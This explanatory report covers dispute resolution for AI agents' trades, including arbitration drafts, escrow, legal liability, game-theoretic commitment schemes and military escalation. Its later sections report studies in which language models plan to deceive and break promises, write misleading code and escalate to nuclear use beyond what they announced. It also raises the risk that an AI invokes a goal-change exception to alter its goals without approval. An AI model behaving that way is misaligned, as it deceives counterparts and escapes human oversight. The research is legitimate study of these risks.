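ADP has no escrow stage, in which a third party would hold the money until the dispute was over. The example award relies on a blockchain program to enforce payment, but that works only if the program already controls some of the loser's money. Otherwise, the winner still has to collect the payment. ADP also has no fixed deadlines and no defined appeal stage. Kotecha aims to resolve disputes in days instead of months, but the speed would depend on the rules the parties chose.

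### Escrow, deadlines and appeal under ADRP

ADRP starts before the trade, when each principal signs a mandate that sets the governing law, the fees and the list of possible arbitrators. The order includes tests for the goods, such as the file format or the number of different reviews. An outside payment company holds the buyer's money in escrow. In Stone's template, the seller gets the money if the buyer does not object within 72 hours.

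A buying agent that finds a fault can only flag it. The company itself, or a delegate such as its compliance team, has to file the dispute and pay a fee. ADRP sorts trades into three tiers. Trades in the lowest tier settle at once and allow no dispute. These are the limits for the other two:

| Step | Middle tier (up to $1,000) | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
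| Who decides | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Escrow period | 7 days | 21 days |

The company that bought the $400 dataset would pay a $40 fee. A random draw that anyone can verify picks the arbitrators, so neither side can choose friendly ones. After both sides submit evidence, the panel can release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split it. The buyer gets the $40 back if it wins and forfeits half or all of it if it loses. Either side can appeal once, at one and a half times the original fee rate, to a new panel of five.

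The ruling is a separate signed record that takes precedence over the seller's delivery log without changing it, so the log can remain accurate even though the buyer gets a refund. The payment company then carries out the ruling without the loser's cooperation.

Escrow is the most useful element in either proposal because it holds the contested money and enforces the decision, but it covers only the price. If the faulty reviews ruined a $20,000 training run, an ADRP panel could return at most the $400 and the fee. An ADP panel could award the $20,000 but would hold no money to pay it.

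In Stone's example, a small business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland without naming the state. The agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine, but the business meant Portland, Oregon. An AI panel returns $175 to the business, along with half of its $25 fee, and gives the hotel $75. This ruling could be contentious because the hotel supplied exactly the room that the agent ordered, and the misunderstanding was between the business and its own agent. Sellers might be reluctant to join a scheme that made them pay for most of such a mistake.

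### Disputes that last longer than the trade

An ADRP panel has up to four hours to decide even a small dispute. In that time, an agent that bought something every second could make 14,400 more purchases. Escrow also ties up money. A seller that sold one $400 dataset a minute would have about $1.7 million in escrow at any moment if each payment stayed there for 72 hours.

Only principals or their delegates can file disputes, so someone also has to review the agents' complaints. Stone suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its trades over 30 days, so that a rich company can't harass others with claims. A buyer that made 10,000 purchases in that period could file 50 disputes. If 1% of the purchases went wrong, it would have 100 valid complaints and could not file half of them.

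The procedure costs too much for very cheap goods, since the minimum fee of $1 is twice the price of a 50-cent purchase. Automatic tests could settle many complaints without a panel, but only if buyers write good tests. Stone developed ADRP with a group of AI agents, two of which doubted that buyers would. One estimated a 25% chance that a typical order would contain adequate tests, and the other estimated 35% to 45%. These are guesses, and Stone wants a 90-day trial before general release to measure how many orders have usable tests.

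The Legal Context Protocol is a standard for attaching contract terms to agents' payments. Its guidance, *Level 4*, advises that settling disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of low-value trades. It suggests that a trusted intermediary instead compare the goods with what was promised, before or around the time of payment. In the dataset example, the intermediary could count the different reviews before releasing the $400. This would take seconds, but it would work only for qualities that software can measure.

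### Two drafts without official standing

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. ADP expired on 17 April 2026, apparently without a renewal. ADRP is active until 8 March 2027, but the IETF's record lists no group or publication route for it.

Both authors have a commercial interest. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the first service based on ADP. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the arbitrators on ADRP's list.

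Stone's ambitions for ADRP shrank between versions. The April 2026 version was intended for the IETF's standards track and described the arbitration mandate as a written agreement that complied with US arbitration law. The September version is informational and advises users to seek legal review in each jurisdiction, though its introduction keeps some of the older, more confident wording.

The April version also gave the buyer an automatic refund if the arbitrators missed their deadline, so a dishonest buyer could have profited by flooding them with work. In September, Stone recommended keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel instead. But the September table of time limits still lists the automatic refund, so two developers could follow the same document and build systems that pay different people.

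### Procedures that already operate

There has been little trade of this kind to learn from. In April 2026, an American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been "as many press releases" about purchases by agents as there had been transactions. By July, Visa (2026) was reporting live purchases by agents at participating merchants in Europe.

Buyers who pay by card can ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution* reports that disputes are typically resolved 60 to 120 days after the purchase. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider but create no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases. A customer whose agent bought the wrong thing therefore uses the ordinary process, and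 the merchant usually bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched the customer's instructions. Chargeflow sells help with chargebacks, so it has a reason to stress the risk to merchants.

Companies are also trying to prevent or cover agents' mistakes. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, in which users approve each purchase with a biometric check. This should prevent some disputes, but agents can then buy only as fast as their users approve. American Express promises in *The next generation of commerce* (2026) to protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, but only "in the future". None of this helps people who pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money), because those payments have no chargebacks by default.

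Payment protocols for agents supply evidence for disputes but don't decide them. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google launched, a user can sign a mandate that limits what an agent may buy. The agent then signs for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against those limits and return signed receipts. In the dataset dispute, these records could prove that the company had authorised a $400 purchase, but not that the reviews were usable. AP2 explicitly leaves resolving disputes to others.

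The Legal Context Protocol adds the contract terms to this evidence. Each payment carries a fingerprint of the terms, which can include the governing law and a dispute procedure. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private dispute resolution, launched the protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the AAA acknowledges that the protocol proves what the parties agreed to but doesn't make the agreement enforceable. The AAA could gain business if more contracts named it as arbitrator.

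The AAA also has an AI arbitrator, but the dataset dispute would not qualify for it. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that both sides must agree to use it and a human arbitrator reviews the draft decision and can change it. Aceris Law reports that the AAA planned to extend it in 2026 to insurance cases and to disputes between payers and providers.

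A better option is for the companies behind the two agents to take their dispute to a group of arbitrators that the AAA launched in July 2026, which they could do if both agreed. The group's remit includes agentic commerce, meaning trade in which AI agents act for people or companies, according to *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026).

Kleros is more open to agents. It picks jurors at random from people who have deposited its cryptocurrency tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose some of their deposit. A blockchain program can hold the disputed payment and send it to whichever side wins the vote. The program can't detect whether a person or an AI agent controls an account, so two agents could in principle be the parties if their contract named Kleros in advance. But the vote moves only the money that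 the program holds. By contrast, the Legal Context Protocol's promoters point out that courts in more than 170 countries can enforce an AAA award.

### Why the principals have to be the parties

AI agents are not legal persons, so they can't own a refund or owe damages. The word "agent" can mislead because in law it usually means a person or company with authority to act for a principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that the computing term matches only part of the legal idea.

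Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. ADRP likewise makes the principals the only parties to a dispute. ADP lets agents file claims, but each claim names the organisation behind the agent.

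The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, proposes a rule for deciding whose action it is when an automated system acts. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome alone does not change this. The model law is a template for countries to adopt and has no legal force until they do.

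In Stone's hotel example, the booking in Maine would therefore count as the small business's own action. The business might still have a defence, because the model law has a separate article on unexpected actions and leaves the legal consequences to other rules. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for trade between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved these terms as of May 2026.

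An arbitrator also needs the principals' consent. If an agent accepted an arbitration clause by clicking a button, a court might have to decide whether the click bound the agent's principal. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that the court would need to know how and when the clause was accepted and how much discretion the agent had, but would not have to decide whether a machine can be a legal person. ADRP avoids some of this uncertainty because the principal signs the arbitration mandate before the agent starts trading. A confused or compromised agent could still place an order that its principal never intended, a related problem that Stone acknowledges and ADRP doesn't fully solve.

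If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, and the court may examine how the arbitrators reached it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes unresolved questions about how much automation US federal arbitration law permits. ADRP's AI panels are more open to such challenges than the AAA's system, in which a person makes the final decision. Escrow lets the winner collect without going to court first, but the loser could still sue to get the money back.

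### What later compensation can repair

Compensation works best when people can measure the loss and someone can pay for it. A refund would largely make up for the faulty dataset if the buyer noticed the duplicates before using it. A fixed penalty in the contract would do the same for a late delivery. But a refund can be unfair to the seller, because a dishonest buyer could keep a copy of the data and use it after getting the money back.

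A bad trade is harder to put right once other trades depend on it. Cancelling one stock trade, for example, can leave a linked trade in place. If the buyer's agent had already sold a thousand customers forecasts based on the faulty reviews, refunding the $400 would not correct the forecasts. Each customer would need to make a separate claim, and some might never learn that the data were bad.

Other harms are irreversible. Compensation can't make private records secret again after an agent has published them, restore files that had no backup, or remove the debris after two satellites collide. To prevent such harm, a protocol has to hold the action before it takes effect.

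Arbitration also depends on an earlier agreement, but agents can clash without having traded. The three agents on Anthropic's migration server had bought nothing from one another, and no contract gave an arbitrator authority over their users. Even if the users had signed an ADRP mandate, it would only have helped decide who should pay afterwards.

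## Game-theoretic proposals: binding commitments and less harmful conflict

Game theorists have studied what agents with opposed interests can do when they recognise no common authority to arbitrate. Most of their proposals rely on binding commitments, which are promises that an agent can't break and that its opponent can check. People would choose these commitments beforehand, and the agents could then settle a conflict as fast as their software runs.

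### Chicken and the race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two companies' agents are in a similar position if each insists on its own setting for a shared server and the server fails when neither backs down.

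Suppose A can prove that it will dare no matter what B does. B now gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, so B swerves and A gets 5. B would gain as much by committing first. But if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, they crash and both get −9.

Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, comparing a commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car. An agent that takes time to study its opponent may discover a commitment that it has to give way to, so it has a reason to bind itself before thinking the matter through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each alter themselves to punish bullies, but use different formulas for a fair share. When they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

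Kokotajlo argues that even if intelligent agents see such a disaster coming, each would still gain by committing early, although all of them would do better if they all waited. He also admits that he isn't certain the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued against Kokotajlo's view, but its author soon found a possible flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a slight overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster.

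The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives another example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent that knows about the clause can trigger it by demanding more, so each AI may decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

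### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can also help agents cooperate if each agent's commitment depends on the other's. Suppose two programmers face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to share disk space. If both share, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one shares, that programmer gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 2 when they could have had 3.

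Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each programmer submit a program that can read the other's code. Both can submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, refuse.*

Two copies of the program recognise each other and share, so each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else gets at most 2. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts work in a similar way, because each party's commitment depends on the other's. Shops' promises to match competitors' prices also work this way, and they can keep prices at monopoly level.

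Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text. An extra space or a different variable name would stop two programs from sharing even if they otherwise behaved the same way. Companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical ones.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the comparison with a simulation. The program shares outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, ending the chain of simulations after 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain shares, each one above it copies that choice, and both programmers get 3. Someone who submits a program that always refuses gets only 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 against this program.

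Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer find in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs are relatively robust, partly because they respond the same way to two opponents that act alike. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the approach to agents that may first have to reveal private information to each other. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about the opponent's code.

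None of these repairs settles who should yield in Chicken. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In Chicken that minimum is 1, which a player gets by swerving when the other dares. One pair of matching programs can therefore give A 5 and B 1, another can do the reverse, and a third can give each 3. Each program enforces its deal by daring if the other program doesn't match. If A submits the program that favours A and B submits the one that favours B, they crash, so each player still has a reason to commit first, now to a program.

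### Mediators that act for whoever delegates

Agents that can't read each other's code could both hand their decisions to a mediator. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out Monderer and Tennenholtz's definition, in which a mediator acts only for the agents that ask it to and, unlike an arbiter, has no authority over the others.

In the disk-space example, the mediator could announce that it will share if both programmers delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will refuse on that programmer's behalf. If the other programmer delegates, delegating yields 3 and refusing yields 2. If the other doesn't, delegating has the same result as refusing. A programmer therefore risks nothing by delegating, provided that the mediator keeps to its plan.

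*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that needs less trust. Each agent states what it would do alone and whether the mediator may change that choice. The mediator looks for changes that leave none of the agents that gave permission worse off. In one game, agents reserve places at restaurants with limited capacity. If two agents chose the same full restaurant, the mediator could send one elsewhere.

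A mediator for Chicken could toss a coin to decide who dares, giving each player an average payoff of 3. To discourage players from staying out, it would have to dare on behalf of anyone who delegated alone. But if the player who stayed out had already committed to daring, this policy would cause a crash, and a softer policy would reward that player. The mediator therefore has to be in place before either player can commit.

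### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree who should yield, they may still be able to make a failed negotiation less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. If both send armies to claim it, each gets −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The governments leave the decision to expert negotiators, whose choices they can't predict.

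Both governments can instruct their negotiators to send no armies, but to treat a clash of claims as if it were still a war worth −3. The negotiators face the same choices and scores as before, so they should claim the desert exactly as often. But if both claim it, only the countries' leaders turn up and each country actually gets 1, while everything else stays the same.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. This one is "safe" because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how the negotiators would have played. In one equilibrium of the game, each country claims the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

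Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another in every case, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption becomes doubtful if the negotiators can make further binding commitments themselves, because they could then start their own race to commit first.

### A simulated fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same idea to AI systems, which could agree to accept the result of a simulated war if their bargaining fails. Suppose two agents contest a prize worth 10, each would win a fight half the time, and fighting costs each of them 8:

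real fight: ½ × 10 − 8 = −3

simulated fight: ½ × 10 = 5

The agents still have to bargain as if a fight would do each of them 8 units of damage. Suppose each can either demand the whole prize or offer to split it. If only one makes a demand, it gets all 10, and if neither does, each gets 5. With real fights, an agent that expects the other to demand everything does better by offering to split, getting 0 instead of −3. If the agents instead count a simulated fight as 5, demanding is always better, because it gets an agent 5 instead of 0 against a demand and 10 instead of 5 against an offer. Both will therefore demand everything, and every dispute will end in a simulated fight.

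With free and accurate simulations, each agent would still average 5. But the improvement would no longer be safe. An agent that would have received 10 because its opponent backed down would now average only 5, so it would have a reason to reject the arrangement. The higher demands are also dangerous if an opponent won't accept simulations, because the fight is then real.

If the agents bargain as before, simulating fights changes only how much they lose when bargaining fails. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each demands the whole prize 62.5% of the time, so they fight in about 39% of disputes. Each agent would average about 1.9 per dispute if the fights were real and 5 if they were simulated.

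Whether the loser accepts the simulated result depends on how much a real fight would reduce its payoff. Here the loser gets 0 by accepting, which is better than the −3 it could expect from fighting. If fighting reduced its payoff by only 4, the loser could expect 1 from a real fight and would have a reason to start one. The agents would then need someone to enforce the simulated result.

The odds in a simulation also have to match those of a real fight. The tournament that agents devised on Anthropic's migration server used a measure that favoured one side, so it was a different way of choosing a winner. A fair simulation could require each agent to reveal its strengths, and an opponent might use that information against it later.

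People have sometimes limited the damage of war in similar ways. The research agenda mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy and getting away.

### Surrogate goals and outside bets

A surrogate goal redirects a threat to something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of someone who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner can instruct the business's AI agent to treat the other side burning $100 of its own money as equally bad. Burning the money would cost the other side the same as buying the advertisements, and threatening to do so is as likely to work. But if the agent refuses and the other side burns the money, the owner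 loses nothing.

The other side has to believe that the agent really has this surrogate goal. Even then, the other side would have no reason to prefer threatening to burn money if both threats worked equally well, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate.

Two threats that cost the same in dollars may carry different risks for whoever makes them. In one of the study's scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Spreading rumours could get the company sued, whereas carrying out the surrogate threat, burning its own money, would be much less risky. The company might therefore make more surrogate threats, and an agent that gives in just as often would pay more in total.

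Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Each contained an ordinary threat, an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one.

Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, and in the second, it rewrites that threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responds without being told about surrogate goals, so it can't reason that the threat is harmless.

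The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for the trained models.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's second assumption requires agents to treat equivalent situations alike, and the poor results from simple prompting suggest that language models don't do this automatically. The models were old, though, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. By default, even some strong ones gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. The models could only give in or refuse. The study tested only the target's side of the arrangement, not whether an attacker would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

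Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a different way to keep conflict costly for the agents without destroying anything. In their Chicken game, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having agreed beforehand what will happen for each pair of answers. If both write "dare", they choose a safe outcome worth 6 in total but pay 24 to an outside investor. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid both choosing "dare".

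The investor pays the players in advance for this chance of receiving 24. In the game's equilibrium, each player writes "dare" one time in six, so both do so one time in 36. The chance is worth 24 ÷ 36, or about 0.67, which the players can split. The scheme works only if money can stand in for everything at stake and the investor can't influence how they play.

### Agreeing on an improvement and resisting exploitation

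Several safe improvements may exist for the same conflict, and the agents have to agree on one. Suppose the first of the two agents contesting the prize believes it would win a real fight 70% of the time, while the second puts that chance at 50%. A simulation using the 70% estimate would give the first agent 7 on average and the second 3, while one using even odds would give each 5 on average. Both agents prefer either simulation to a real fight, but they may still fight if they can't agree which to use.

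*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. Each agent submits a program that keeps its original demand but proposes less harmful outcomes if the demands clash. If the proposals match, the agents use one of them. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each will prefer to submit such a program, and neither will end up worse off than if it had accepted the other's full demand. If both demand the whole prize, this guarantees each at least 0 instead of −3. The paper proves that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum, so the agents aren't guaranteed the 5 that a simulated fight would give.

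Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements existed much more often, and were larger, when the players could pay each other as well as write down their choices as above. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could argue about how to divide the gains.

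An agent could exploit a safe improvement by demanding more once it knows that failed negotiations will do little harm, much as an insured driver might take more risks. Its opponent could refuse to cooperate unless the agent makes the same demands it would have made without the improvement. But the opponent can't tell from a log of the negotiation what those demands would have been, so it would have to inspect the agent's program or goals.

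The Center on Long-Term Risk promotes safe improvements, but it acknowledges that researchers have not settled when agents would choose them. It says one algorithm in the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues needs revision because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages opponents to bargain harder. The existing results also assume that agents commit independently, but in a commitment race, each agent tries to influence the other by committing first.

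Surrogate goals can also conflict with ordinary safety rules. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. But then an AI that could not reach anyone would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal to avoid a disastrous conflict. The agenda suggests an exception for such cases. The exception would need very careful wording, because an AI might use it to justify other changes to its goals.

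### Promises, contracts and code in tests with language models

Nearly all these proposals need commitments that opponents can verify, and ordinary promises by language models are a poor substitute. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models played six games over 10 rounds. In each round, a model planned privately, announced an action publicly, and then chose what to do. Most of the broken promises were planned, including more than 90% of them under the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every promise in another.

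Some models also treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as empty talk. This produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. Agents from different companies could therefore exchange correctly formatted messages and still disagree about whether those messages are binding.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models easily break public promises when it benefits them. The researchers wrote these promises, and argue that models would probably also break promises they wrote themselves. That is plausible, but a model might be more likely to keep a promise it chose to make.

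Language models cooperate more when software enforces their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on four games in which everyone does better by cooperating but each player has a reason not to. When the models played a game only once, with no mechanism to support cooperation, they all consistently acted selfishly. The paper also tested repeated games, reputations, mediators, and contracts that require payments for particular actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated games were much less effective when the models' partners kept changing, as they might for agents on the open internet.

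The disk-space example shows how a contract can change the choice. Suppose a programmer who refuses to share must pay 2 to one who shares. If the other programmer shares, refusing now gives 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 3 for sharing. If the other programmer refuses, sharing gives 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 2 for refusing. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by sharing, whatever the other does. The models' reasoning fits this, since most of them justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest.

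These results support the theory in cases where someone can enforce an agreement. In the experiment, software reliably carried out every contract and mediator decision. For enforcement outside experiments, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest legal contracts or blockchain programs that anyone can inspect. But a court or blockchain that both sides accept is a kind of common authority. The games also left out the hardest part of Chicken, which is deciding which model should give way.

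Program equilibrium requires agents to understand each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 short programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but even the best result means misreading about one program in eight. A real agent is also much harder to read than a short program, because most of its behaviour comes from a neural network. Its opponent would also need proof that the code it had read was the code actually running.

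In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to cooperate honestly, some only to maximise their score, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that frequently wrote misleading code, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

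Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both honest cooperators and deceivers could form stable populations. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

The programs relied heavily on reading their opponents' code only in the first match. After that, they responded mostly to how opponents had played. Each match of the prisoner's dilemma lasted 10 rounds, long enough for agents to reward cooperation and punish selfishness without reading code. The experiment shows that language models can write programs that cooperate, but it is only weak evidence for Tennenholtz's result, in which agents that meet just once cooperate because they can read each other's code.

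## Military AI systems and agreements between states

Armed forces are unlikely to let an opponent read their code, and no court can enforce a contract between them during a crisis. Some of their systems could also start shooting before anyone has negotiated. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, calls this danger a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010. In a flash war, opposing automated systems would respond to each other faster than commanders could judge what was happening. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock markets have circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

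### From a drifting boat to missile fire

Suppose two rival navies, A and B, patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. A's boats switch on their targeting radar if anything comes within 2 km. B's boats treat targeting radar as a threat and call in armed drones. A's air defences shoot down armed drones that approach its boats, and B's missile batteries fire at whatever shot down its drones. Each rule probably seemed defensive to the officers who approved it. But if a current carries one of B's boats within 2 km of one of A's, the four rules together lead to missile fire, although nobody on either side decided to start a fight.

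Speed alone doesn't cause the escalation. In a crude model, each side answers the other's last action with one that is *k* times as severe:

severity of response *n* = *k*ⁿ × severity of first action

If *k* is 0.8, the fifth response is a third as severe as the first action, and the clash dies out. If *k* is 1.2, the 13th response is more than ten times as severe. Officers who took an hour over each response would need 13 hours to reach that point and would have many chances to stop, while systems that took two seconds would reach it in 26 seconds.

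A machine's mistake could start such a sequence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Nobody fired back because the aircraft and the batteries were on the same side, but an opponent might have.

Competition could also push armed forces to remove the people who would catch such mistakes. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a country might feel it had to match a faster opponent's speed even if the opponent was making bad decisions. Each side would then have a reason to leave itself less time to think, as in a commitment race.

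### Command rules and states' own interests

Commanders have good reasons to keep control of their weapons and usually limit what each may do. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon couldn't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it had to stop or request input from an operator. In the strait, B could break the chain at its last and most dangerous step by requiring an officer's approval before its missile batteries fired.

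Most weapons are also much slower than trading programs. A missile flying at 270 metres per second takes about three minutes to travel 50 km, and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. Cyberattacks and radio jamming have fewer physical limits, so automated systems could exchange many more of them before a person could intervene.

States also have an interest in avoiding accidental war, especially nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they could strike back after an attack. By the same reasoning, a country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike would have more reason to automate its response. According to the paper, psychology and organisational habits will probably matter more than the technology itself.

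Leaders have sometimes treated the loss of a machine as a minor matter. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This is evidence that drones can make a clash less dangerous, but only because a person had time to reconsider, which an automatic rule to return fire would not have allowed.

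The argument that a flash war is unlikely is therefore strongest for large attacks, which senior commanders control closely, and weaker for defences against incoming missiles. Many warships have guns and missiles that can fire automatically, because their crews might have only seconds to react. Two fleets with such defences could have a short, deadly exchange of fire even if both governments wanted to avoid a war.

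### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), an early study of the problem by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame between forces that made heavy use of autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals that armed forces send each other, particularly signals meant to calm a crisis.

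One game can show how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is. Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios. The game also predates today's language models, and its players had to imagine much of what the machines would do.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, found less reason for concern in 2023. Its crisis games varied the level of a rival's AI between groups of players, as in a randomised trial. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which generally combined several kinds of pressure. But the games tested how people plan when they are unsure about a rival's machines, while a flash war would start between the machines, possibly before people had met to plan.

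### Language models as national leaders

Newer simulations put language models in the leaders' place. In an early one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Discover Magazine reported on, all the models tended to escalate, but those models are long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in disputes over borders, resources or a government's survival. In every turn, the models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender and diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, and explained their reasoning as they went.

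At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. When one model did so, its opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time. No model surrendered or fully accepted its opponent's demands, though some temporarily reduced their violence. In 86% of the games, simulated accidents made actions more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent could not easily tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

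GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated much further when it had a deadline. This is worrying for military use because time pressure is the main reason to give such decisions to a machine. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low but went further than announced when they rose, so its early honesty poorly predicted its later behaviour.

These games are better evidence about how the models judge a crisis than about a flash war, because the models took turns and the games did not test what happens when systems respond within seconds. All three models are now outdated. No government has said it would give a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. A game that offers a long list of nuclear options may also encourage players to use them.

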